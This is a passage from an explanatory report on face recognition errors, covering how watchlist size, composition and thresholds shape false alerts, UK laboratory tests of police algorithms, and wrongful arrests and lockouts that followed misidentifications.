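A few such people can account for many of the false alerts. If 1% of passers-by have a personal FMR of 1 in 10,000 and everyone else's is 1 in a million, the average FPIR with 10,000 people enrolled is about 1.6%, and the 1% receive about 39% of the false alerts.

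### Where the formula fails

The comparisons in a search are not independent, because they all use the same probe. A blurred probe can raise many scores at once. Galleries also often hold several photographs of one person, and a passer-by who looks like that person tends to match all of them or none. Both effects concentrate false matches in fewer searches, so the true FPIR is lower than the formula gives.

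The 63% chance of a false match would be right for a man if the watchlist were replaced with 10,000 new random strangers every time he passed a camera, but a real watchlist changes slowly. If he resembles one person in 10,000, about 37% of random lists of that size contain nobody he resembles, and cameras using those lists would hardly ever flag him. The other 63% contain at least one such person, and cameras using them might flag him nearly every time. Real cases fall between these extremes, since scores vary with light and pose. So the formula is better at predicting how many people a system will flag than how often it will flag any one of them.

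Some algorithms do not search the way the formula assumes. Many developers compare the probe with every template and sort the scores. Others then adjust each score according to the others, a step called normalisation, so whether two faces match depends on who else is in the gallery. In NIST's illustration, normalisation raises the best score from 9.81 to 10 and lowers the runner-up from 6.63 to 5.03.

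A third design arranges the templates in advance, for example in a graph that links similar faces, and follows the links towards the closest match, so it never compares the probe with most of the gallery. With some of these algorithms, the FPIR stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. NIST therefore advises testers to measure search error rates directly instead of calculating them from a 1:1 test.

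### Who is in the gallery

Because most false matches are between people of the same sex and similar ethnicity, the formula for a mixed gallery has to treat each group separately. For a person from group i, when the risk is small,

FPIRᵢ ≈ Σ nⱼ × FMRᵢⱼ,

where nⱼ is the number of people from group j in the gallery and FMRᵢⱼ is the rate at which people from groups i and j falsely match.

NIST gives an example of a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate (FMR) is 1 in 100,000 between two different women, 1 in 10 million between two different men, and zero between a woman and a man. For a woman who is not in the gallery, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is about 20,000 × 0.00001, or 20% (18% by the exact formula). For a man who is not in the gallery, it is 0.8%. If the system searched for 1,000 such women and 1,000 such men, it would wrongly return someone for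 about 200 of the women and eight of the men, even though women make up only a fifth of the gallery.

The owner of the gallery could remove this difference without changing the algorithm by enrolling 1,000 women and 99,000 men, which would make the FPIR about 1% for both sexes. With 50,000 of each, it would be 39% for women and 0.5% for men.

The gaps in NIST's search leaderboard also depend on who is enrolled in the gallery. NIST corrects for this by dividing each group's FPIR by the number of its members in the gallery, which gives an "implied" FMR. This correction shrinks the gap between East Asian and East European women from 200-fold to about 60-fold and widens the gap for West African women from 19-fold to about 50-fold, so the two gaps looked very unequal mainly because of who was enrolled.

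Even a small number of enrolled people can put others like them at risk of misidentification. With the Innovatrics algorithm discussed earlier, the FMR between two Nigerian women over 65 was about 1 in 72 at the same threshold. If a gallery held 100 such women, a search for another would wrongly return at least one of them about 75% of the time. A sensible search system would use a stricter threshold, but these women would still face a much higher risk than others.

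### Passing the same camera 200 times

POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that the first permanent police face recognition cameras went into use in South London in October 2025. Someone who passes such a camera once every working day passes it about 200 times in ten months.

Suppose the average false alert rate is 1 in 5,700 passes, an estimate from one of the tests below. If everyone runs the same risk, the chance of at least one false alert in 200 passes is 1 − (1 − 1/5,700)^200, or about 3.4%. If all the risk falls on 1% of people, each of them has a false alert once in 57 passes on average, and about 97% of them have at least one in 200 passes.

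| Per 100,000 people, 200 passes each | Equal risk | All risk on 1% of people |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | about 3,500 | about 3,500 |
| People with at least one | about 3,450 | about 970 |
| People with five or more | none | about 280 |

If everyone faces the same risk, nearly everyone who has a false alert has just one and could reasonably treat it as bad luck. But if the risk is concentrated in some people, hundreds would face repeated police stops on the same street, and changing their route might be all they could do about it.

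### The UK test and its 400 volunteers

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes the single set of photographs and videos used in all the main public tests of British police systems. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, collected the set in July and August 2022 with police help. About 400 volunteers, from film extras agencies and the police cadets, joined the crowds at five live deployments in London and Cardiff. Each volunteer walked past the cameras about ten times.

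The laboratory later replayed the videos against a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs, with about 30,000 images from each combination of sex and three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white). The forces' real watchlists had fewer than 10,000 images, and with a list that small, 4,000 walks would produce too few false alerts to compare. Mansfield ignored alerts for members of the public, because nobody knew who they were.

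The software was NEC's NeoFace, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. At the default threshold of 0.60, it missed 11% of walks by people on the watchlist and gave 12 false alerts, involving seven volunteers. At 0.62, it gave two false alerts, both for the same volunteer, and at 0.64 it gave none. A threshold of 0.56 produced false alerts for 33 volunteers, of whom 22 were Black, eight Asian and three white, although white volunteers made 45% of the walks and Black volunteers 29%.

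Mansfield judged the system equitable at thresholds of 0.60 and above because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. With seven people, only a very large difference could have been significant. The stronger argument for these thresholds is that false alerts were so rare that few people in any group would have one.

The same software also searched the gallery with still photographs of the volunteers. One person's photographs scored above 0.60 against five people in the gallery. Mansfield called this person an outlier and could not find the reason for the high scores. A look-alike or a twin would explain a match with one person, but somebody who matches five is more like the wolves in the 1998 study.

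### The same faces against two watchlists

Mansfield also estimated what would happen with more realistic watchlists. One had 10,000 people in the proportions that the Metropolitan Police arrest, and the other had 1,000 in the proportions for South Wales. The faces, the software and the threshold (0.56) stayed the same:

| Person searched for, not on the list | London list | South Wales list |
|---|---|---|
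| Black woman | 1 in 920 | below 1 in 100,000 |
| Black man | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 84,000 |
| Asian man | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 67,000 |
| White man | 1 in 5,800 | 1 in 32,000 |

White men have the lowest FPIR of these four groups in London and the highest in South Wales. If only the size of the list mattered, every group's rate in South Wales would be a tenth of its London rate. Black women's rate falls to less than a hundredth, because the South Wales list contains so few Black women, while white men's falls to only about a fifth. The rates for white men rest on very few high scores, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, it is hard to describe any algorithm as biased against a group by a fixed amount, because the amount changes with each force's list.

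### One woman and a change of threshold

In March 2026, the laboratory published results for another live system on the same videos, this time with 401 volunteers and 180,000 images on the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) uses a rule that any significant difference between groups must not matter in practice. To judge that, it takes a guideline from the College of Policing that FPIR should usually be below 1 in 1,000. The verdicts here are for a list of 18,000:

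| Threshold | Misses | False alerts | Volunteers with a false alert | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6.2% | 48 | 27 | Not equitable |
| 50 | 8.3% | 21 | 10 | Not equitable |
| 55 | 10.7% | 7 | 3 | Equitable |
| 60 | 13.3% | 2 | 1 | Equitable |
| 63 | 16.9% | 0 | 0 | Equitable |

With a list of 1,800 people, the system would also pass at thresholds of 45 and 50, since every group's FPIR would be ten times lower. The result therefore depends on the threshold and the size of the watchlist as much as on the algorithm. A force that passed at 50 with a small list could fail after adding people to it, even if its software stayed the same.

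With three people involved, the test at 55 could not detect a difference of any ordinary size, so the change of verdict between 50 and 55 does not mean that the system began to treat people equally. At 55, with 18,000 people on the list, the estimated FPIR was about 1 in 1,200 for Black women, close to the College's limit, and zero for white people.

We can work out how many of the seven false alerts at threshold 55 each person set off, because each group's published FPIR is the average of its members' personal rates. The 60 Black women averaged 0.83%, so their personal rates add up to 50%. The standard error of that average is also 0.83%, and the two are equal only when one person has all the errors. So one woman set off a false alert on about five of her ten walks. A Black man and an Asian man set off the other two, one each. If all 401 people had been equally likely to set off a false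 alert, the chance that one of them would set off five of the seven would have been less than one in a billion.

She also set off both false alerts at threshold 60. At threshold 50, the average and standard error for Black women (2.67% and 1.73%) are consistent with her setting off an alert on all ten walks and four other Black women doing so once or twice each.

At a threshold of 50, she accounted for ten of the 16 false alerts among Black women. Without her, the estimated FPIR for Black women with a list of 18,000 would fall from about 1 in 375 to about 1 in 1,000, which is the College's limit. The groups would still differ, because four of the other 59 Black women had a false alert and none of the 168 white volunteers did.

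The average of 1 in 5,700 does not describe her risk either. The laboratory measured seven false alerts in about 4,000 walks, or 1 in 570, and divided that rate by ten to estimate the rate for a list of 18,000. Dividing by ten is reasonable for a crowd. But if one photograph on the long list caused all her alerts, a list a tenth as long would have a one in ten chance of including it. She would have a false alert on half her walks if the list included that photograph and on none if it did not.

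In the NEC test, the last volunteer to have false alerts as the threshold rose was also a Black woman in her twenties, from the same pool of volunteers. The published tables do not identify either woman, but the test records could show whether they are the same person. If they are, two companies' algorithms both had the most trouble with the same face, which would be good evidence that some people are hard for current face matchers in general.

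### Searches for a suspect

When police search for a suspect after a crime, the person in the probe image is usually the one they want to find. A false positive harms someone else in the database, who may become a suspect. POST links this kind of search to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

Police forces across the UK run such searches on the Police National Database, using software from Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports 3,914 searches with photographs of the volunteers who were not in the gallery, which again held about 180,000 images, and 3,513 searches for people who were in it. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the searches for people in the gallery.

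At a threshold of 0.8, it still missed only 1% of people, but the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black people combines 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men, so it describes neither group well. The rate for white people appears to come from a single person, so the exact ratios between groups (about 100 for Asian people compared with white people) are unreliable, though the difference is far too large to be chance.

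At a match threshold of 0.7, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match 72% of the time for Black women and 8% of the time for white men. At 0.9 there were no false matches for any group, but the software missed 8% of the people it should have found. People disagree about which threshold police forces should use.

POST puts the real database at more than 16.5 million facial records, about 90 times as many as the test gallery. If the formula held for this software and the mix of people were the same, an FPIR of 4.0% in the test would become about 98% in the full database, and 0.04% would become about 4%. The true averages would be lower, because some people are much more likely than others to be misidentified, but a threshold that looks lenient in the test would still produce false positives far more often in use.

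The laboratory tested an algorithm from Idemia, which the Home Office plans to use for the same purpose, on the same photographs. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the highest score between two different people was 3,051 and the lowest between two photographs of the same person was 3,981. Any threshold between them gave no errors of either kind. A looser threshold, 2,212, gives an overall FPIR close to Cognitec's at 0.8 and so makes it possible to compare how the two spread their errors:

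| FPIR | Cognitec at 0.8 | Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White people | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian people | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black people | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Idemia's differences by ethnicity were too small to be significant, even at a threshold with a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 5%. Cognitec's gaps were much larger, and because the volunteers and the gallery were the same, the difference must come from the algorithm.

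Idemia's perfect score is still weaker evidence than it looks. The photographs were good, staff retook the blurred ones, and the volunteers' enrolled photographs were very recent. The sample also had only 401 people. If one person in 500 were a wolf or a goat for this algorithm, the test would have about a 45% chance of including none. The laboratory also excluded comparisons between a pair of identical twins from the false positives for both algorithms.

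### Who appears on the list of suspects

Because a search tends to return people who resemble the probe, the people whom police search for affect who falls under suspicion. The laboratory estimated this for Cognitec at a threshold of 0.7, with searches in proportion to arrests in England and Wales:

| Group | Share of searches | Share of wrongly returned people |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
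| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

If police searched for equal numbers from each group, Black women would be 37% of the people the software wrongly returned, instead of 9%. The National Physical Laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. That is true of the number of Black women affected, but the table also shows that Asian men's share of the false candidates is nearly four times their share of the searches. That gap would remain under any realistic mix of searches. Some of it comes from the test gallery, which had equal numbers from each group. The Police National Database presumably has many more white men, who would take up more of the places on its candidate lists.

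### What the police count

Live use gives much lower error rates than the tests. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) announced the force's report on September 2024 to September 2025, when live facial recognition led to 962 arrests. POST gives 2,077 alerts for the period, of which 2,067 were correct and ten were false. The force's false alert rate of 0.0003% comes from those ten false alerts among more than three million faces. The force's later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, gives 12 false alerts from more than three million faces for the year before.

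The 0.0003% is a share of the faces scanned. It is close to an FPIR because almost nobody who passes a camera is on the watchlist. The ten false alerts were also about 0.5% of all alerts, which measures how often an officer who responds to an alert approaches the wrong person.

*1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against the technology, describes a British Transport Police pilot that had almost the same false alert rate per face and whose only alert was wrong. Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate after 61 correct alerts, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists no false alerts in six consecutive deployments from 12 December 2025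 to 9 January 2026.

| Where | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London streets, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | about 1 in 300,000 | 0.5% |
| London stations, 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | about 1 in 330,000 | 100% |
| Sussex | 180,000 | 61 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Greater Manchester | 116,308 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The station cameras were no more likely than the street cameras to flag an innocent passer-by. They found nobody on the watchlist, so their only alert was false. In Sussex, a system with London's false alert rate would have produced no false alerts about 55% of the time, so a perfect record there is not evidence of a better system. The "100 percent" figure also leaves out everyone on the watchlist whom the cameras missed.

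The London rate is far below what the 2023 test would predict at a threshold of 0.60, the threshold POST gives for the 2,077 alerts. Mansfield estimated one false alert per 6,000 people for a watchlist of 10,000, or about 500 for three million faces. The most likely explanation is that the force used a stricter threshold. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) shows a minimum threshold of 0.64 at its January deployments, with about 16,800 people on the watchlist, and Mansfield found no false alerts at 0.64. Officers may also have failed to recognise some false alerts, since the log has separate columns for alerts they could not confirm.

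Eight of the ten false alerts in London involved Black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. But even a small sample can show a significant imbalance if the imbalance is large. If the ten alerts involved ten different people, the probability of eight or more being Black by chance would be below 5% unless about half or more of the people scanned were Black. The force's conclusion therefore depends on the racial makeup of the people scanned, which a count of faces does not record.

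The count also includes a person each time they pass a camera, so a commuter who walks past one 200 times adds 200 to the total. If the system never flags her, it deletes her image each time. Police can therefore calculate the share of passes that end in a false alert, but not the share of people who have had one.

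## What happens to the people a deployed system fails or misidentifies?

A false match can lead to an arrest, and a false rejection can cut someone off from a payment or a job. False matches are better documented because arrests leave court records and lawyers collect the cases.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union, name 14 people whom US police arrested between February 2019 and August 2025 after relying on wrong facial recognition results. Most people in the known cases are Black. In March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine cases. News4Jax (2026) reported in June that lawyers for one of the 14 put the total at more than two dozen. The list of 14 is the safest figure because it gives a name, a police force and a date for each case.

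Software alone did not cause these arrests. Somebody had to look at the result and agree with it.

In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated account holders at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. According to Yu and Wessler, a bank investigator sent a security-camera image to an email list of police and private investigators. A member of the list ran a face search and replied with the name and photograph of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland.

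The investigator told police in the first county that the name came from facial recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties learned only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first investigation. A single search result had begun to look like independent evidence as it passed between counties. The detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought Williams and the suspect looked alike. They did not check whether Williams could have been in Maryland, or follow up a name on a fraudulent cheque. In June 2021, security staff at a military base found the warrants during a routine identity check, and Williams spent six months in jail.

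Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. A face search with a grainy image returned Robert Dillon as a possible match, and a restaurant employee then picked him out of a photo lineup, according to the ACLU of Florida, which is suing on his behalf. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. Police arrested him at home in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

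The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the warrant application left out the poor quality of the image, Dillon's denial, a licence-plate search indicating that his vehicles were not in the county, and physical features that set him apart from the suspect. These are one side's allegations, and the city does not comment on pending litigation.

Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the search gave Dillon a similarity score of 93% and that the system uses Idemia algorithms. A similarity score is not the probability that the match is right. An Idemia algorithm made no errors in the British test, but Dillon's search used a grainy image.

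### Why a second look adds so little

A photo lineup is meant to check a suspicion against a witness's memory. But a face search returns the people in a database who most resemble the offender, and if the offender is not in the database, it can only return innocent look-alikes. Police then put one of them in a lineup with people who look less like the offender, and even a witness with a good memory may well choose the look-alike.

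Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect from a lineup of six 80% of the time. If they pick an ordinary innocent suspect only by chance, one time in six, a pick multiplies the odds of guilt by nearly five. But if the innocent suspect is a look-alike whom they pick 70% of the time, a pick raises the odds by only about 14%. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to lineups that followed a face search. An officer who compares the two photographs has the same difficulty, because the software chose them for their resemblance.

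Police could have used other evidence. Yu and Wessler report that Michael Oliver had full tattoo sleeves, that Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and that Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. In Nijeer Parks's case, police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

Police departments generally tell officers that a match is only a lead. News From The States reports that Jacksonville's sheriff has said he would probably throw out an officer who offered a match as probable cause. Dillon's lawyers say the sheriff's office ran the search. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, cites a Washington Post investigation that found officers routinely ignoring such rules and arresting the most likely match without investigating first.

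### A wrongful arrest without a false match?

The best-known case of 2026 may not involve a matching error. Someone used a fake US Army identity card to take thousands of dollars from banks in North Dakota in April and May 2025. FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* reports that, according to charging documents, facial recognition had identified Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, as the person in the surveillance videos.

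But police in neighbouring West Fargo had run the photograph on a fake ID through their own software, as Fargo's police chief explained in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that the search had included the surveillance images. If the ID carried a photograph of Lipps, the software may have matched it correctly, and the mistake was to assume that the person holding the ID was the person pictured on it.

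A detective compared the result with Lipps's driving licence and social media photographs, according to Particle.news' *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months*. That comparison could not reveal the mistake if the face on the card was hers. WITN's *Grandmother says she was wrongfully put in jail for a crime* (2026) reports that US marshals arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July while she was babysitting four children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before she was transferred to North Dakota, and detectives did not properly interview her until 19 December. Her bank records showed she was more than 1,200 miles from Fargo at the time of the fraud, and the charges were dismissed on 24 December. By then she had lost her home because she could not pay her bills.

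Lipps is one of the 14 people on the ACLU's list. The list therefore counts arrests in which police misused a search result, which is not quite the same as counting the matcher's false matches.

### What a list of cases can show

The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher than 14. Several people on the list could show that they were hundreds of miles away, or that they looked obviously different from the suspect. An innocent person who lived near the crime, had the right build and had spent the evening alone would find it much harder to prove the mistake. Some defendants may never learn that a face search led to them. Yu and Wessler say that the Maryland police concealed the search from the court when they applied for a warrant for Williams.

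The list also doesn't show what share of facial recognition arrests are wrongful. New York City's police made 2,878 arrests from facial recognition in its first five years of use, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but that figure doesn't show how many of those people were innocent. The 14 cases can't show how much of the racial imbalance comes from the algorithms either, because police may search for Black suspects more often and police galleries may contain more Black people.

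The cases also don't show whether the same people are misidentified repeatedly. But the risk remains after release, because another search for the same offender may return an innocent person's photograph again as long as it stays in the gallery. Williams still worries about coming to the attention of police for another crime she did not commit.

### Rite Aid's watchlist

Face recognition in a shop can wrongly flag far more people than a police search, because cameras check every customer. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used it from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. Staff confronted customers after false matches, ordered some to leave and searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federation of American Scientists lists poor photographs and badly trained staff among the causes.

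The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. It noted higher false positive rates in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities. Rite Aid had also placed the system mainly in non-white neighbourhoods, so customers there were more likely to be scanned and, once scanned, more likely to be wrongly flagged.

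According to the FTC's 2023 complaint, a single enrolled image set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 stores in cities as far apart as New York and Los Angeles. Nearly all of them must have been false. In the terms of the 1998 study, the image made its owner a lamb, but the system harmed the customers it mistook for that person. Deleting the image would have prevented all of those alerts. The company settled, so no court tested the FTC's allegations.

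### Searches by British police

In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, reported on retrospective facial recognition, which searches for a suspect using an existing image such as a CCTV still. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an account of the findings by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, says that UK police ran 291,341 such searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match.

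The 74% includes searches that returned only the wrong people, so it is not a success rate. The inspectors found that some officers had placed "excessive reliance on potential matches without carrying out sufficient checks". They also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Someone whose photograph should have been deleted can therefore still come up as a suspect.

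An operator checks the software's list before passing a match to investigators, according to POST. At a rate of 74%, about 216,000 searches gave operators at least one face to consider. If operators and investigators together accepted the wrong person in one of every 1,000 of these searches, they would wrongly pursue about 216 people a year. The real number is unknown, and the inspectors found that police did not always record their use of the technology. Without a record, a person suspected twice because of the same look-alike cannot show that it happened before.

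The UK's data protection regulator also found weaknesses when it audited five police forces. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance was better for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches. Public debate has mostly been about live cameras, but the less visible retrospective searches appear to have weaker controls.

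### People the system rejects

A false rejection seldom makes the news. The person goes home without the money or food they came for, and the system may record only a failed attempt, as it would for an impostor.

India uses its Aadhaar identity system, which holds the fingerprints and iris scans of more than a billion people, to check people collecting subsidised food. Manual work can wear fingerprints down, and people who do it are often poor, so those who most need the food may also be the most likely to fail the check.

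The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied the biometric requirement in the state of Jharkhand with a randomised experiment covering 15 million beneficiaries, comparing areas that had introduced the check with areas that had not yet done so. By itself, the check did not reduce the diversion of food, and beneficiaries who had not previously registered an ID received about 10% less. This is strong evidence that stricter identity checks can take food away from people entitled to it. But those people lost food because of missing registrations, so the 10% does not measure how often the scanners rejected worn fingers.

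Workers who find jobs through an app can lose their income because of a false rejection. Uber Eats removed a Black courier in the UK from its app in 2021 after its checks returned repeated mismatches between his selfies and his stored photograph. He brought a discrimination claim with support from Britain's equality regulator, and Uber settled it in 2024. The settlement did not establish whether the matcher, the photographs or something else was at fault.

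People with facial differences, for example from a genetic condition or an injury, have described similar problems with driving licence photographs and online identity checks. Sometimes the software does not detect a face at all. These accounts show that people are locked out, but not how many.

### When trying again doesn't help

Operators often answer complaints about false rejections by pointing out that people can try again. How much this helps depends on the person's own error rate. The table assumes three tries per check, independent of each other, and a worker who has to pass 250 checks a year:

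| Chance of rejection on each try | Chance of failing all three | Failed checks per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in a million | almost none |
| 20% | 0.8% | 2 |
| 60% | 22% | 54 |
| 95% | 86% | 214 |

A worker at 20% might never complain about the software, but two failed checks a year could be enough to lose the job if the company treats them as signs of fraud. The calculation also underestimates failed checks, because three tries in the same minute usually share the same light, camera and enrolled photograph, so someone who has just failed is more likely than usual to fail again.

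A falsely matched person doesn't even have this limited protection. If a camera flags the same customer on a second visit, staff may take the second alert as confirmation of the first, although both probably have the same cause.

Lockouts can also make a system's published error rate look better. In system B, the earlier example in which ten people fail every time, the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 1%. If those ten stop using the system after three tries each, it records 30 rejections in 19,830 attempts, and its FNMR falls to about 0.15% even though the software has not improved.

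## What reduces these errors, and who pays for the reduction?

The easiest way to reduce false matches is to raise the match threshold, which is a single setting, but this causes more missed matches. On a phone, the owner sometimes has to try twice but is better protected from strangers unlocking it. In a police search, the benefits and harms fall on different people. Fewer innocent people come under suspicion, but some offenders go unidentified, which harms their victims.

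A higher threshold lowers everyone's risk of a false match, but it can leave groups further apart in relative terms. Suppose scores between strangers follow a bell curve in two groups, and the scores in group B run half a standard deviation higher than in group A:

| Threshold (standard deviations above group A's average) | False matches per million, A | False matches per million, B | B divided by A |
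|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,350 | 6,210 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 32 | 233 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 12 |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 eliminates nearly all of group B's false matches, yet a buyer who looked only at the ratio would think the system had become less fair. Ratios are useful for comparing algorithms, but they don't reliably show whether a stricter setting has helped anyone.

A higher threshold stops most of one person's false alerts once it is above the scores that person usually gets. The woman who set off most of the false alerts in the Corsight test had none at a threshold of 63, but at that setting the system missed people on the watchlist on about one in six of their walks.

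Police can also lower a threshold, which exposes more passers-by to false alerts. For live cameras, the National Physical Laboratory recommends 0.64 and the Home Office has adopted it, but forces can go lower without asking a judge, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. PoliticsHome's *Home Office keep no record police use live facial recognition* quotes a policy from Suffolk Police, which aims to stay at or above 0.55 on its own system but might go lower when looking for suspects straight after a terrorist attack.

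### The Police National Database threshold

The best-documented dispute over a threshold concerns the Police National Database. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey reconstructed much of it from internal police documents.

The Home Office had some evidence of the software's unequal errors before 2024. It upgraded the algorithm in 2021, and its tests the following year found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men. In March 2024 it received a draft of the National Physical Laboratory's findings, which showed a potential bias, according to *Police*, a Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026).

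Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy across forces, ordered a higher threshold for suggesting a match. It reversed the order the following month because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

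The Home Office says forces now make about 25,000 searches a month. At that volume, the stricter threshold would cut the number that return a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500.

According to police documents, the stricter threshold significantly reduced the impact of bias by race, age and sex, but it badly damaged operational effectiveness, and "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". Jones told Parliament in March 2026 that the Home Office issues no guidance on the threshold, and that one chief constable sets it for all forces, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches.

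The Home Office defends the software by citing its accuracy and the human checks on its results. Its *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test reports that the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the gallery. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must look at every possible match, and they must find other evidence before acting.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, asked whether it becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias, and called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. Others objected to the secrecy. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, but the government did not publish the test until December 2025. *Biometrics* (Hanson, 2025), another ministerial answer, says the Home Office briefed the data protection regulator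 before publication. The regulator had learned of the bias only the week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (ICO, 2025), which calls this disappointing given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. APCC (2025), the association of the police and crime commissioners who oversee forces locally, said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design". POST links the wrongful arrest in January 2026 to such a search.

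Neither side knew the most important number, how many of the lost possible matches were the right person. If nearly all were wrong, the stricter threshold mostly saved the police unnecessary checking, but if many were right, it let offenders escape. The laboratory's test doesn't answer this question, because it used good photographs, and a CCTV still of the right person will often score much lower. The police complaint is plausible, but the 56% and 14% figures don't separate right matches from wrong ones. Forces could have found out by rerunning searches from solved cases at both thresholds and counting the offenders that only the stricter one missed.

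The Home Office and the police chiefs have refused to say what threshold the system now uses. The inspectorate's figure of 74% for the year to March 2026, which CaraComp reported, may not cover the same searches as the 56%, but it does not suggest that the stricter setting is back in use.

### A newer algorithm

A better algorithm moves the scores for pairs of images of the same person further from the scores for pairs of different people, so it can reduce both kinds of error at once. The police were searching with a version of Cognitec's algorithm released in 2020, although the company had updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. In NIST's tests, the company's false match rate for its worst-served group, West African women over 65, fell from 1.9% in 2018 to 0.5% in 2024. At that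 rate, one in 200 pairs of different women from this group would still match.

The gap between groups can remain after an upgrade. CaraComp cites a Federation of American Scientists figure that the top-performing system of March 2025 produced 358 times as many false positives for West African women over 65 as for East European men aged 35 to 50. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the differences persisted in September 2026.

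The Home Office chose a different supplier, Idemia, whose algorithm made no errors over a range of thresholds in the laboratory's test. The government committed £26 million to a national system built around it. In March 2026 Jones said that police would try it out "in the coming months" and then decide whether to roll it out. In November the inspectors still reported bias in the algorithm for retrospective searches.

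The choice of threshold remains open to argument despite Idemia's clean result. The national database is far larger than the test gallery, so some strangers will presumably score higher than any did in the test. Blurred images will also lower the scores of the right people. If the two sets of scores overlap again, somebody will have to choose which error to accept. Under the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, later changes to the national setting are a matter of operational policy for the police. In November 2026, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposed an independent body with powers to enforce standards. Such a body could at least require the police to publish a change like the one in 2024.

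Upgrading the algorithm often changes who does badly, so some people whom the old software recognised every day may start to fail even if the overall error rate falls. Templates from different algorithms are also generally not comparable, so an owner who has deleted the photographs must ask everyone to enrol again.

### Balanced training and thresholds for each group

Only the developer can change the training data. More images of a poorly represented group should make its members easier to tell apart, but equal numbers of images didn't produce equal accuracy in the training experiments. A developer therefore has to test different mixtures and see which groups' accuracy improves. For the same reason, a supplier's claim that it trained on balanced data is weak evidence that its errors are balanced. More varied training data also doesn't help with a finger without ridges or a photograph taken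 in the dark.

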